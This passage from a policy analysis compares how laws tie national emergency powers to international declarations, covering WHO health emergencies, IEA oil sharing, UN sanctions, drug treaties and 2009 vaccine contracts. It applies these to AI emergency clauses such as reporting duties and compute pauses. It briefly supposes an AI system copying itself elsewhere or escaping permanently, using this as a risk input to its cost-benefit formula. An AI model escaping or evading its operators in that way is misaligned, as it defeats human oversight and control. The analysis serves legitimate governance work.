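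- the US health secretary has declared a public health emergency
- a country has notified the WHO of the event as a possible PHEIC
- the WHO's Director-General has determined that it is a PHEIC
- the Director-General has issued temporary or standing recommendations about it.

The American provision is in one respect the most automatic, because its definition is met as soon as the Director-General determines a PHEIC, whether or not any US official agrees. A notification to the WHO is also enough, so the definition can be met before the WHO has decided anything. But before anyone can be confined, the disease must be on the president's list and the CDC must issue an order about that particular person.

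On 31 January 2020, the day after the WHO declared the PHEIC, the CDC used its quarantine power on 195 people whom the government had evacuated from Wuhan. The reference to the WHO very likely made no difference. The health secretary declared a national public health emergency the same day, which met the definition separately, and the CDC's director could also have met it with a determination of the agency's own. The extra condition for interstate travellers did not apply because the evacuees had arrived from abroad.

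### The European Union

WHO recognition of a public health threat can also relax the EU's rules for approving medicines. Under Regulation 507/2006, the European Commission can grant a medicine a *conditional marketing authorisation*, which allows a company to sell it before all the usual clinical evidence is available. The company must supply the missing data later, and the authorisation lasts one year at a time. Medicines that can qualify include those for emergency use in response to a public health threat recognised by the WHO or the EU.

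For these emergency medicines, the regulation also lets a company apply with incomplete data from laboratory and animal studies and on the medicine's manufacture and quality. Recognition therefore reduces the evidence needed at the start, but the company must still apply, the European Medicines Agency must conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the Commission must decide whether to approve the medicine.

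The EU conditionally authorised two COVID-19 products in 2020, the antiviral drug remdesivir in July and the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine on 21 December. By then both the WHO and the EU had recognised the threat, and a vaccine could also qualify for conditional authorisation because it targeted a life-threatening disease. As in the United States, the WHO's finding was one of several ways to satisfy the law.

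The debate about AI emergencies is mostly about duties and prohibitions, but a declaration could also suspend rules that hinder a response. For instance, it might let competing developers share technical details of a dangerous fault when competition or confidentiality rules would normally prevent it. A mistaken declaration would then do limited harm, because no company would have to stop anything.

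### The absence of a strictly automatic rule

None of these provisions starts a compulsory measure on the WHO's decision alone. In the United States and the EU, the decision changes how the law classifies an event or a medicine, but an official must still order a quarantine or approve a product. In Germany and Switzerland, it supports a finding only if there is also a threat to the country. The *Lancet* figures do not rule out stricter rules elsewhere, because they count references without sorting them by effect. Still, lawmakers seem to have been unwilling to let a WHO decision trigger compulsory measures by itself, even though it has a written procedure and known criteria.

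This was at least partly deliberate. The German ministry's notes in 2020 expressly ruled out an automatic effect, and the Swiss government later did the same. One reason may be that few parliaments would let a WHO official trigger health emergency powers, which include confining people, closing schools and requisitioning goods. The health examples are therefore fairly good evidence that an automatic compute pause would meet resistance, but weaker evidence that an automatic reporting duty would, because it is far less intrusive.

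Villarreal describes how some constitutions require a legislature or court to validate the executive's declaration of an emergency, either before or after it takes effect, because unjustified declarations have often served as a cover for abuse. In the German and Swiss laws, the WHO can supply part of that outside confirmation. A government that relies on a WHO declaration cannot invent a crisis, because it does not control the Director-General. This is a reason to use an international finding even when it doesn't speed up the response. In both countries, however, the government or parliament can avoid this check by acting on domestic grounds alone.

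For AI, the requirement of a national threat would suit some measures better than others. A government should check whether anyone in the country uses a foreign model before restricting access to it. But requiring a national threat before a reporting duty starts would be close to self-defeating, because the government needs the reports to find out whether the country is at risk. A statute could therefore require local evidence for access restrictions but not for reporting duties.

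References to an international finding can also settle whether existing emergency law applies. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies' report *Law and public health emergency preparedness and response* (2021) found that the legal definition of "disaster" in a number of states excludes health emergencies or is unclear about them. Many disaster laws are probably at least as unclear about an AI system spreading through computer networks. A clause like the American one could remove that doubt on the day of a declaration, while leaving all decisions about the response to national officials.

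A declaration can trigger emergency powers only if national law provides them. Martin and colleagues compared the pandemic plans of 11 European states with their laws and found that only two had specific legal authority for every measure in their plans. Some plans relied on closing borders, compelling people to work or using unlicensed drugs when no specific law allowed it, although Belgium and France had broad general powers that might have covered such measures. Powers also varied among the 23 states in the wider survey, of which 20 could close schools, 12 could order quarantine and nine could compel vaccination. Even if all 23 had tied their laws to the same WHO declaration, it would have activated different powers in different states.

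Mexico and the United States both declared national emergencies during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Villarreal explains that the declarations had different legal consequences because the two countries divide emergency powers differently.

### Opposition to the WHO in national law

When the CDC proposed the American definition in draft rules in 2016, some members of the public complained that its reference to the WHO would surrender US sovereignty. The agency kept the reference, but replied in the final rules that its actions would not be subject to the WHO's instructions and that a PHEIC was only one way of identifying a public health emergency. In 2023, Texas and Oklahoma sued the federal health department over the definition.

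Some states passed laws aimed at the WHO. A 2023 Florida law bars public bodies and schools from adopting or enforcing an international health organisation's policies unless state law or an emergency order from the governor authorises them. A 2024 Louisiana law denies the WHO, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum any jurisdiction or power within the state. The WHO's recommendations are not binding on anyone in Louisiana anyway, so such laws mainly limit what a state's own officials can do voluntarily. Neither law can override federal quarantine rules.

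President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. This did not by itself remove the country from the IHR. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) explains that WHO membership and being a party to the IHR are legally separate, as are the procedures for leaving the organisation and for rejecting amendments. Leaving the WHO also does not remove references to it from domestic rules. The Director-General still declares emergencies, and a national definition that names those declarations applies until it is amended. A country could therefore have laws that still depend on WHO decisions after it has lost its say in them.

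In July 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States rejected the 2024 amendments, largely on sovereignty grounds. Kennedy wrongly warned that the WHO would have the power to order lockdowns. Under the amendments, the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

The objection to the quarantine definition is harder to dismiss. The WHO could not detain Americans under it, but a foreign official's decision did change an event's status in US law without any American's agreement. Someone who objects to that on principle has read the rule correctly. The clause also brought the CDC years of political trouble for very little gain, because the agency's own director could make the same determination at any time.

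An AI law would probably face the same attack, and a stronger one if the declaring body could affect American companies. This is a good reason not to add an international reference for the sake of appearances. If a national regulator can already demand reports whenever it sees a danger, a clause that lets it do so after a declaration adds no power and gives critics something to attack. The reference is worth defending when it does something the regulator's own powers do not, such as starting the reporting duty at night or when the regulator is unwilling to confront a national champion.

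Switzerland's debate over its Epidemics Act has been more about who decides. In September 2013, 60% of voters approved the act in a referendum, after a campaign largely about compulsory vaccination. Ten years later the Federal Council proposed a revision. The federal health office (Bundesamt für Gesundheit) conceded in its factsheet *Dreistufiges Lagenmodell wird präzisiert* (2023) that the pandemic had exposed uncertainty about the conditions for a special situation and about moving between levels.

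Under the proposal, the Federal Council would formally determine that a special situation exists. It would first have to hear the cantons and the responsible parliamentary committees, which would add a step. The health office said explicitly that the government decides this autonomously, by assessing the danger in Switzerland, and that a PHEIC does not automatically create a special situation. The revision would thus resolve the ambiguity in Article 6 in favour of conditional activation.

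The same Swiss proposal contains a duty that would begin earlier. When there is a concrete and particular danger to public health, federal and cantonal authorities would have to prepare for a special situation by readying their crisis organisation and building up resources for contact tracing or vaccination. The danger itself would trigger this duty, not a WHO declaration, but an AI law could make a similar duty begin automatically on an international declaration. Officials would then have to staff a crisis team, confirm whom to call at each developer and check which public services depend on the affected model. The duty would bind only the government, so a company would have nothing to challenge in court, and some of the preparation would already be done if a minister later decided to restrict the model.

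## Oil, sanctions, drug and vaccine rules tied to international decisions

Outside emergency health law, some governments have tied their actions more closely to international decisions. Oil-importing countries agreed in the 1970s to share fuel when a shortage passes a set size. Many states freeze a person's assets as soon as the United Nations adds that person to a sanctions list. The United States must control a drug when a treaty requires it. In 2009, several European governments had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect when the WHO raised its influenza alert.

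### The 7% threshold for sharing oil

During the 1973–74 oil crisis, the industrial countries of the OECD could respond jointly only if all of them agreed. In November 1974, 16 governments signed a treaty to create the International Energy Agency (IEA) and let its staff start emergency measures.

Under the amended treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the measures begin when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7%, and members with more than their fair share of the remaining oil must supply those with less. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A single country that loses more than 7% can also ask for help. It absorbs the first 7% itself, and the other members make up the rest.

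The IEA's staff, the Secretariat, decides whether supplies have fallen far enough to trigger emergency measures. A committee of member governments then has four days to check the data and report. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within another two days and has two more to stop or change the measures. If it does neither, the members must carry them out within 15 days. Stopping them takes a special majority. According to the IEA's history of its first 20 years, this meant about three quarters of the members, holding at least 60% of the votes, so the United States could not have blocked activation alone.

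This is close to automatic activation, but the 7% figure leaves more room for judgment than it seems to. The Secretariat has to estimate the coming shortfall, partly from what companies and diplomats tell it. In 1980 its executive director, Ulf Lantzke, also told members that the system was meant for wars, embargoes and major disasters, not for strikes, ordinary market fluctuations or shortages that would soon end.

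The IEA's oil-sharing system has apparently never been activated. The agency's history records no activation up to the mid-1990s and only one formal request, which Sweden made in May 1979 after the Iranian revolution disrupted oil exports. Sweden's shortfall exceeded 7%, but the Governing Board found too little support for activation and asked the Secretariat to study the case. The Secretariat attributed the shortfall to a severe winter, price controls, technical problems and lower Soviet deliveries. Several oil companies offered to consider helping, and the shortage eased before anyone had to share oil.

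A country had passed the numerical threshold without getting the promised response. The unused system may still have had some effect. In December 1980, ministers agreed on milder measures, such as drawing on stocks and discouraging panic buying, partly to keep any member from reaching the point where it could demand activation. A strict automatic rule can give governments a reason to act earlier, even if they never intend to let it take effect.

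### Negotiated oil releases

Instead of using the sharing system, IEA members have negotiated joint releases from their emergency stocks. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six: in 1991 during the Gulf War, in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in March 2026. The page does not mention the 7% threshold. Under the current procedure it describes, the Secretariat assesses the disruption and may recommend a release, and the members then decide.

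How fast this works depends heavily on politics. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and two months later the IEA was still declining to act. An editorial in the trade press, the Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990), complained that the 7% trigger had always seemed arbitrary and too loosely measured, and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share oil anyway. The members implemented a plan only when the allied offensive against Iraq began in January 1991, as the GAO's *International Energy Agency* recounts. (The GAO is the US Congress's audit office.)

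International Energy Agency (IEA) members acted much faster in 2026. War in the Middle East began on 28 February and soon cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. On 11 March, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest collective action so far. They reached agreement 11 days after the war began, whereas the formal procedure can take more than three weeks after the Secretariat's finding. An automatic procedure is therefore not necessarily faster than negotiation, especially if it includes several rounds of review.

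The 2026 disruption was probably the best test the 7% rule will ever have. The IEA (2026) called it the largest in the history of the oil market. According to the Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*, producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day by May, which is over a tenth of world supply. That doesn't prove that IEA members crossed the threshold, because the treaty counts only their own supplies. China, which is not a member, absorbed some of the loss by cutting its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May, according to the IEA. Still, if governments did not use the sharing system in a crisis this large, they seem unlikely to ever use it.

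Delivering the oil took much longer than agreeing to release it. Members had released about 164 million barrels by May and 330 million by mid-October, seven months after the decision, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Each member could set its own pace to suit its circumstances. By October, diesel prices had reached records in many markets, and the members agreed to speed up the remaining releases and put diesel first, Abnett and Hansen reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026).

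The release also shows how political a negotiated decision can be. The IEA says its emergency system is not a tool for influencing prices. Yet in the Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026), the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced that the members had agreed to "President Trump's request to lower energy prices". The two accounts are compatible here because there was plainly a real emergency. But a powerful member could make a similar request when the emergency was less clear.

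### How national oil laws refer to the treaty

Under American law, an IEA decision gives the president a legal ground to act but does not trigger any action by itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), the government generally cannot sell oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve unless the president finds that a severe supply interruption, or the country's obligations under the IEA treaty, require it. The U.S. Code's *International oil allocations* also allows the president to order companies to supply oil to other IEA members. The GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) describes the timing and size of releases as being at the president's discretion, within the conditions set by Congress.

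In March 2026 the United States contributed over 40% of the largest collective action in the IEA's history without needing the treaty clause. It supplied its 172 million barrels as an exchange, in which companies borrow oil and later return it with extra barrels as a premium. The first offer, for up to 86 million barrels, set premiums of 18% to 22%. Exchanges rely on a provision that Congress wrote for filling the reserve. As the think tank Employ America points out in *A Quick Reaction to the SPR Exchange*, this provision does not require the president to find a severe interruption.

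Under New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, as reprinted in 2013, the governor-general may proclaim a petroleum emergency if the country's obligations under the IEA treaty appear to require emergency measures. The government can then regulate how people produce, distribute and use fuel, even where this conflicts with other acts of parliament. It cannot use these powers to set prices. When the governor-general revokes the proclamation, all the emergency regulations lapse. Combining a condition for starting the emergency with the automatic end of regulations on revocation is sensible when the powers are this broad.

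The New Zealand act also shows a risk in tying powers to a formal obligation. If IEA members agree on a voluntary release, it may be unclear whether the treaty requires any action, and so whether the government can make a proclamation. An AI law could have the same gap. If it provides for a compute pause only when a treaty requires one, and governments respond to every crisis with a negotiated statement, the clause will never take effect.

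### UN sanctions lists

The UN Security Council can require all member states to freeze the assets of people it lists, such as supporters of al-Qaida or Islamic State. A committee with the same 15 members as the Council decides on new names by consensus. States then apply the freeze in different ways.

In Britain, Australia and New Zealand, a UN listing of a person under the al-Qaida and Islamic State regime takes effect without a further decision by the government. A British bank that finds a customer has been listed must freeze the account without waiting for a minister. Ministers can still license some payments, such as basic living expenses, and can ask the UN to remove someone from the list.

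Switzerland adopted the same approach in a March 2016 ordinance that automatically applies changes to the UN's sanctions lists. Swiss health law does not give WHO declarations this automatic effect, probably because Security Council sanctions are binding and a listing affects only a few named people.

The European Commission normally has to add the new name to an EU regulation before the freeze binds banks under EU law. This has often taken days and sometimes longer. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, expects states to apply UN listings without delay, ideally within hours, and has criticised European countries for missing that standard. In 2017, while still an EU member, Britain passed a law to give new UN listings temporary effect until the EU had acted.

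The United States also requires a national decision. Under the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, the president *may* apply economic measures that the Security Council has ordered. The Treasury often lists people before the UN does, using separate American powers, so a system that requires a national decision can still be fast if the government already wants to act. Applying UN listings automatically helps a country most when its own officials have no particular interest in the person listed.

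An account holder can move money within minutes of learning about a sanctions listing, so the account may be empty if the freeze comes three days late. This need for speed is the strongest argument for automatic activation in any of the four fields, and it would also apply to an AI system that can copy itself elsewhere if its operators hesitate.

A mistaken listing can do serious harm. In November 2001, the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin because of their links to a money transfer network. It removed two in August 2002 and the third only in 2006. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, but Sweden could not end the sanctions alone because every member of the committee had to agree. Listed people have also challenged sanctions in court, with some success. Since 2009, an independent ombudsperson has reviewed requests for removal from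 this list. Under a rule adopted in 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council.

The Security Council has used a similar reversal of the default to restore sanctions. Under a 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint by a party to the nuclear deal, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no permanent member could protect Iran alone. France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. The EU restored its own measures within days, but Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid. Although a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, the procedure could not make governments that disputed its use enforce them.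 A compute pause that began over China's objection would probably have the same problem.

### Drug control treaties

American drug law uses a third design, in which the international decision requires an official to act, rather than taking effect on its own or only permitting action.

Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the WHO assesses a substance and recommends whether to control it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes. If the treaty requires control, section 811(d)(1) of title 21 of the U.S. Code directs the attorney general to issue an order placing the drug in one of the five American schedules, which carry different restrictions. The government can skip the lengthy procedure and the findings about the drug's potential for abuse that are normally required. The attorney general decides only which schedule to use, and it must satisfy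 the treaty.

Congress made the link much weaker for drugs under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as stimulants and sedatives. When the UN adds a drug, the US health secretary first decides whether existing American controls are sufficient. If they are not, the secretary can recommend the ordinary scheduling procedure. A secretary who disagrees with the UN decision can ask the State Department to accept it only in part or to seek a review. The convention gives countries 180 days to comply. If the ordinary procedure will take longer, the attorney general must by order temporarily place the drug in one of the two least restrictive schedules. This lets the United States meet its minimum obligations on time while its own experts finish their work.

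A government with a duty to act can still take a long time to do so. In March 2017, the commission voted to control U-47700, a synthetic opioid that had killed dozens of people in the United States. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises the attorney general's powers in this field, issued its permanent treaty-based order in April 2018. The 13-month delay did little harm, because the DEA had already banned the drug temporarily in November 2016 under purely national powers. As with the American quarantine rules, the international decision mostly confirmed what the government had already done.

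The treaty had a greater effect on cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis that does not cause a high. In 2018, US regulators approved a medicine based on it, Epidiolex, for severe childhood epilepsy. The health department considered the risk of abuse so low that it would have supported removing the compound from control if the treaty had allowed it. The DEA concluded that the treaty still required some control and put the medicine in the least restrictive schedule, where it stayed until 2020. The effect was mild because patients could still get the medicine, but the case shows how a link to an international rule can keep restrictions in place after national experts no longer consider them necessary.

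### The 2009 vaccine contracts

After an outbreak of bird flu in the mid-2000s, several European governments worried that vaccine makers could not supply everyone in a pandemic, so they signed advance contracts to reserve part of the companies' production. Many of these contracts did not take effect until the WHO declared phase 6, the highest level of its influenza alert. Under the criteria at the time, phase 6 meant that a new influenza virus was spreading within communities in at least two WHO regions.

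The WHO declared phase 6 for H1N1 swine flu on 11 June 2009. The declaration worked as intended as a trigger for vaccine contracts, giving the governments that held them early priority for doses. Poorer countries had to rely largely on donations. The WHO eventually delivered about 78 million doses to 77 of them, many after the main wave had passed.

But the illness proved fairly mild for most people. Vaccine makers had planned for two doses per person, but one was enough for most adults, and many people did not want even that. Germany's states had ordered 50 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline. They negotiated the order down to 34 million, used only a small part of it and were left with about €240 million of unused vaccine. British ministers had chosen to order enough for the whole population. Their contract with Baxter had a break clause, but the one with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so the government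 had to negotiate a smaller delivery in 2010.

The automatic trigger was only one cause of the surplus. France negotiated much of its order in the summer of 2009, after phase 6 had begun, and still bought 94 million doses. It later cancelled 50 million of them and vaccinated fewer than six million people. Officials can also overbuy when they decide case by case during a frightening outbreak. However, the dormant contracts made it harder for governments to reconsider their orders as evidence about severity arrived, particularly where the contracts had no break clause.

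The surplus led to accusations against the WHO. In May 2009, it had removed a phrase from its website that described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and critics suspected that it had relaxed its definition to allow the declaration. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies. The WHO had not published these interests alongside the guidance and had kept the names of its Emergency Committee's members secret. The same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO's lack of transparency and the waste of public money.

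The WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal criteria for the phases, and that the website text was a general description. Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced the decision. The WHO published the committee members' names when the pandemic ended in August 2010, and said it had withheld them to protect the members from pressure. In 2011, an independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the lack of a severity measure and the handling of conflicts of interest.

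The WHO's defence on the definition is convincing, since H1N1 clearly met the criteria for phase 6. But it also shows the flaw in the contracts, which tied an expensive purchase to how far a virus had spread, when governments mainly needed to know how dangerous it was. An AI law would repeat this mistake if, for example, it started a compute pause when an incident had reached a certain number of countries, regardless of how much harm the incident could do.

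The secrecy did separate damage, because when a declaration moves hundreds of millions of euros, people have reason to ask who advised on it and who paid them. They would ask the same about an AI declaration, because a compute pause could cripple one developer and help another, and many of the people best able to assess a frontier model have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

### When automatic links work

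Automatic links seem likely to work best when the measure is narrow and easy to reverse and the finding is factual. The four cases only partly support this.

The evidence is strongest for the importance of a narrow measure. Sanctions are the only one of the four fields in which many governments let an international decision impose restrictions immediately, and each listing affects a few named people or organisations. Oil sharing, which could force millions of people to use less fuel, has had a nearly automatic trigger for half a century, but it has never been used. This may be partly due to a lack of suitable crises, but Sweden's request in 1979 suggests that governments avoid such a measure even when a country qualifies for it.

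A factual finding helps much less than one might expect. The oil threshold is a number and phase 6 had published criteria, yet the threshold led to no oil sharing and phase 6 led to a large vaccine surplus. Sanctions listings take effect within hours, even though they rest on intelligence that outsiders often cannot check. Whether the finding justifies the particular measure seems to matter more. A listing identifies exactly whose assets to freeze, but phase 6 did not indicate how many doses a country needed.

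The vaccine contracts clearly could not be reversed cheaply, and that proved costly. Sanctions are a partial exception to the need for easy reversal. Governments accept automatic freezes, even though a mistaken one can last for years, because a late freeze may be worthless. The harm from delay is therefore a fourth condition to consider, and it can justify automatic activation even when mistakes are hard to correct. Those mistakes are still unacceptable, and the sanctions system took a decade to develop a reasonably effective way of fixing them.

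For AI, a reporting duty meets nearly all these conditions. An order to cut off one named model resembles a sanctions listing, and could reasonably take effect automatically if the declaration identified the model and the developer had a quick way to contest it. A general compute pause is closer to oil sharing, because it would impose large costs on many companies that had not caused the emergency. The history of the 7% rule suggests that governments might well write an automatic pause into law and then negotiate something milder in an actual emergency.

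## Writing the clause that starts and ends the powers

A statute can tie national powers to an international declaration closely or loosely, and the difference may depend on one word, such as "may" or "must". The five forms below are ordered from the tightest link to the loosest.

| Form | Typical wording | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic activation | "The duty begins when the body declares an emergency." | The measure starts and continues |
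| Automatic activation with a right to cancel | "The duty begins when the body declares an emergency, but the government or parliament may cancel it within 72 hours." | The measure starts and continues |
| International declaration sufficient | "The minister may declare a national emergency if the body has declared an international one." | Nothing starts |
| International declaration necessary but not sufficient | "The minister may declare a national emergency only if the body has declared an international one and the event threatens this country." | Nothing starts |
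| Duty to consider | "The minister must take the declaration into account." | Nothing starts, though a court might order the minister to decide |

### Choosing among the five forms

The British and Swiss asset freezes come closest to fully automatic activation. They still leave some national control, since a parliament can always repeal its own law, but repeal is slow when politicians disagree about whether the danger has passed.

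A right to cancel removes most of that problem, but a short time limit can expire before the government has the evidence it needs. If a declaration had followed Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July 2026, a 72-hour window would have closed on 19 July, a day before OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were dealing with the same incident. The government would have lost its right to cancel just before useful evidence arrived. It might be better for the measure to start at once but lapse after 72 hours unless a minister confirms it. Officials would still have to decide, but they would know more by then. However, a government unable to reach a decision would lose the measure on the fourth day.

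If the international declaration is sufficient, the minister has legal grounds to act but can still decline to. This avoids a court dispute over whether there is an emergency, but it attracts political opposition. In the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking*, the attorneys general of 15 American states asked the federal health department to change the quarantine definition that a WHO decision can satisfy. They argued that the definition unlawfully delegates to the WHO the authority to invoke health emergency powers. The petition overstates the practical effect, because the CDC must still issue an order before it can detain anyone. Even so, requiring a second condition, such as a threat to the United States, would have answered much of the complaint with little disadvantage to the agency.

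If a clause makes the international declaration necessary for using national emergency powers, it gives the international body a veto over them, even if the declaration doesn't activate them by itself. The July breach probably did not warrant an international declaration, so a minister bound by such a clause could not have used the powers during it. Germany and Switzerland avoid this by also letting their authorities act on purely domestic grounds. A legislature might still want the veto if it trusts the declaring body more than its own government.

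A duty merely to consider the declaration would have some force if it came with a deadline. If the minister has to publish a decision with reasons within 24 hours, somebody at least has to look at the evidence that day. A deadline would also strengthen the American rule that officials *must* control a drug when a treaty requires it. That rule sets no deadline for narcotics, and the order on U-47700 took 13 months.

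### When it pays to act without waiting

The expected benefit of an automatic clause depends partly on how often the declaring body will be right. A simple calculation gives that benefit for different measures.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is sound. If it is, automatic activation starts the measure *d* days earlier than a minister would have. On each of those days the measure prevents harm *H* and costs *C*, so the early start is worth (*H* − *C*)*d*. If the alarm is false, a careful minister would never have started the measure. The automatic clause has started it, however, and the government needs *r* days to cancel it, which wastes *Cr*. Automatic activation therefore pays when

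*p*(*H* − *C*)*d* > (1 − *p*)*Cr*

and it breaks even when

*p* = *Cr* / (*Cr* + (*H* − *C*)*d*).

Suppose acting at once saves five days and a false alarm takes three days to cancel. The harms and costs below are also invented. They are in arbitrary units, so only their ratios matter.

A reporting duty might prevent 10 units of harm a day and cause 1. If the alarm is sound, starting early prevents a net 9 × 5 = 45 units over five days. If it is false, the duty causes 1 × 3 = 3 units over three days. The duty breaks even if the alarm has a 3/48, or about 6%, chance of being sound, so an automatic reporting duty is worth having unless more than 15 in 16 alarms are false.

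A compute pause might prevent 400 units of harm a day and cause 300. A sound alarm then produces a net gain of 100 × 5 = 500 units and a false one a net loss of 300 × 3 = 900, so the pause breaks even when the probability that the alarm is sound is 900/1,400, or about 64%. The pause prevents 40 times as much harm as the reporting duty, but it needs a far more reliable alarm because it causes three-quarters as much harm as it prevents.

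The results depend heavily on how fast the government acts. The next table adds a restriction on access to one model. This restriction prevents 60 units a day and costs 20.

| Measure | 5 days saved, 3 to cancel | 5 days saved, 1 to cancel | 5 days saved, 30 to cancel | 20 days saved, 3 to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 6% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Access restriction | 23% | 9% | 75% | 7% |
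| Compute pause | 64% | 38% | 95% | 31% |

If a measure activated fully automatically and ending it took a disputed vote in parliament, cancelling it could take about thirty days. With that delay, an automatic pause is almost never worthwhile, and even a reporting duty needs a fairly reliable alarm. A quick way to cancel therefore greatly strengthens the case for automatic activation, unless the government is likely to cancel even when the alarm is justified, perhaps because the developer concerned is a national champion.

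A slow government also strengthens the case, as the last column shows. But a government that takes 20 days to start a measure will probably need more than three days to cancel one. If it takes equally long to do either, the break-even probability is *C*/*H*, which is 10% for the reporting duty and 75% for the pause.

The formula's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It treats every day of delay as equally harmful, but the main danger may be that an AI system escapes permanently on one of those days. Suppose that, when the alarm is correct, waiting five days also brings a 1% chance of a permanent loss of 100,000 units. That adds an expected 1,000 units to the gain from acting early, and the break-even probability for the pause falls from 64% to 38%. If the chance is 10%, it falls to 8%. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about an automatic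 pause because they disagree about one small probability, which nobody can currently estimate well. A mistaken pause can also cause permanent losses, such as a small developer going bankrupt before the government cancels it.

A few other simplifications matter:

- An alarm has to be sound for the country and the measure in question. If the emergency is real but a pause would do nothing to contain it, then for this purpose the alarm is false.
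- The formula assumes that a minister would eventually act on every sound alarm and never on a false one. Real ministers will do worse at both.
- The clause may change *p*, because a body that expects its declaration to have heavy consequences will probably declare later and on better evidence.

There is no record yet from which to estimate *p*, so the calculation is more useful for deciding what standard of evidence to require. The declaring body could say whether it considers a danger possible or probable, and a national law could require reporting once the danger is found possible but reserve heavier measures for when it is found probable.

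### Fixed and changing definitions

The clause must also define an international AI emergency. It can fix the definition by copying the declaring body's criteria or by referring to the version in force on a certain date. It can also adopt the criteria as the body amends them, which British drafters call an *ambulatory* reference.

Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 includes a *Power to make ambulatory references to international instruments*, which lets regulations refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". If another instrument replaces it, the reference can move to the replacement. The explanatory notes to *Section 106*, which added the provision, mention the regular changes to maritime conventions. Without an ambulatory reference, regulations would refer to the version of a convention that existed when the government made the regulations.

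This makes sense for ships, which need to meet the same rules in every port. The criteria for AI incidents will probably change at least as often as shipping rules, because the technology keeps changing. But a change to a shipping rule usually affects what a shipowner must do, while a change to the definition of an emergency affects when a government can use exceptional powers.

The British provision treats both changes to an instrument's text and supplementary rules made under it as modifications. A legislature should think hard before copying that for AI, because the declaring body could then widen the trigger by revising a technical guide. If a severity scale like that of Gomez and colleagues governed declarations, lowering the threshold from level 4 to level 3 could extend emergency powers to chatbot harm and sexualised deepfakes without most members of parliament noticing.

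A national law that copies an international definition can also become outdated when the original changes. Resolve to Save Lives' *Checklist and Template Report for IHR (2005) Legal Analysis*, a tool for reviewing national health laws that its developers piloted in Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Chad and South Africa, recommends national definitions nearly identical to those in the IHR. This is meant to avoid ambiguity and keep responses consistent across countries. But after the 2024 amendments added the pandemic emergency, a country with an older copy would have needed to update it.

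The phrase "as amended" can also be ambiguous. Some states rejected the 2024 amendments, so governments are now bound by different versions of the same rules. Resolve to Save Lives marks its questions about the amendments separately for this reason. An AI statute whose definition changes when the international criteria are amended should refer to the criteria *as they apply to this country*. Otherwise, a company could have a duty based on an amendment that its own government had refused.

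A reasonable compromise is to let the definition change, but only after a delay. The minister would report each change to parliament, and the change would take effect after, say, 60 days unless parliament objected. Routine updates would go through without a vote, and parliament could still stop a major expansion. The delay may be unnecessary for a reporting duty, since a somewhat wider trigger would do little harm there.

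### If the declaring body is renamed, replaced or left

If the declaring body only changes its name, the clause should still apply, and one sentence in the statute can provide for this. It is harder to provide for a replacement, because a new body might have different members, criteria and voting rules, whereas a new shipping convention usually does much the same job as the old one. For example, a UN body in which several members have a veto might replace a coalition in which none does. A parliament that agreed to link its laws to the coalition's declarations has not necessarily agreed to rely on the UN body's, so it should have to approve the successor.

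A trigger can also disappear. The 2009 vaccine contracts took effect at "phase 6" of the WHO's influenza alert, but the WHO later abandoned the numbered phases. A contract with the same wording today would never take effect. The powers in a national AI law could become unusable in the same way if the law has no domestic ground for activating them.

When a country leaves the international body that declares emergencies, as the United States left the WHO, its laws may still refer to the body's decisions because nobody has changed them. A statute should say what happens if the country leaves. It could let declarations trigger the reporting duty for another year but immediately end their effect on any stronger powers. That would give parliament time to decide and keep warnings useful in the meantime.

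Governments may also dispute whether a declaration is valid, as Russia and China disputed the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. A forged declaration that stopped a rival's training runs would be worth a lot of money, so companies need a secure way to check that a declaration is genuine before they act on it.

### Why national powers need their own end date

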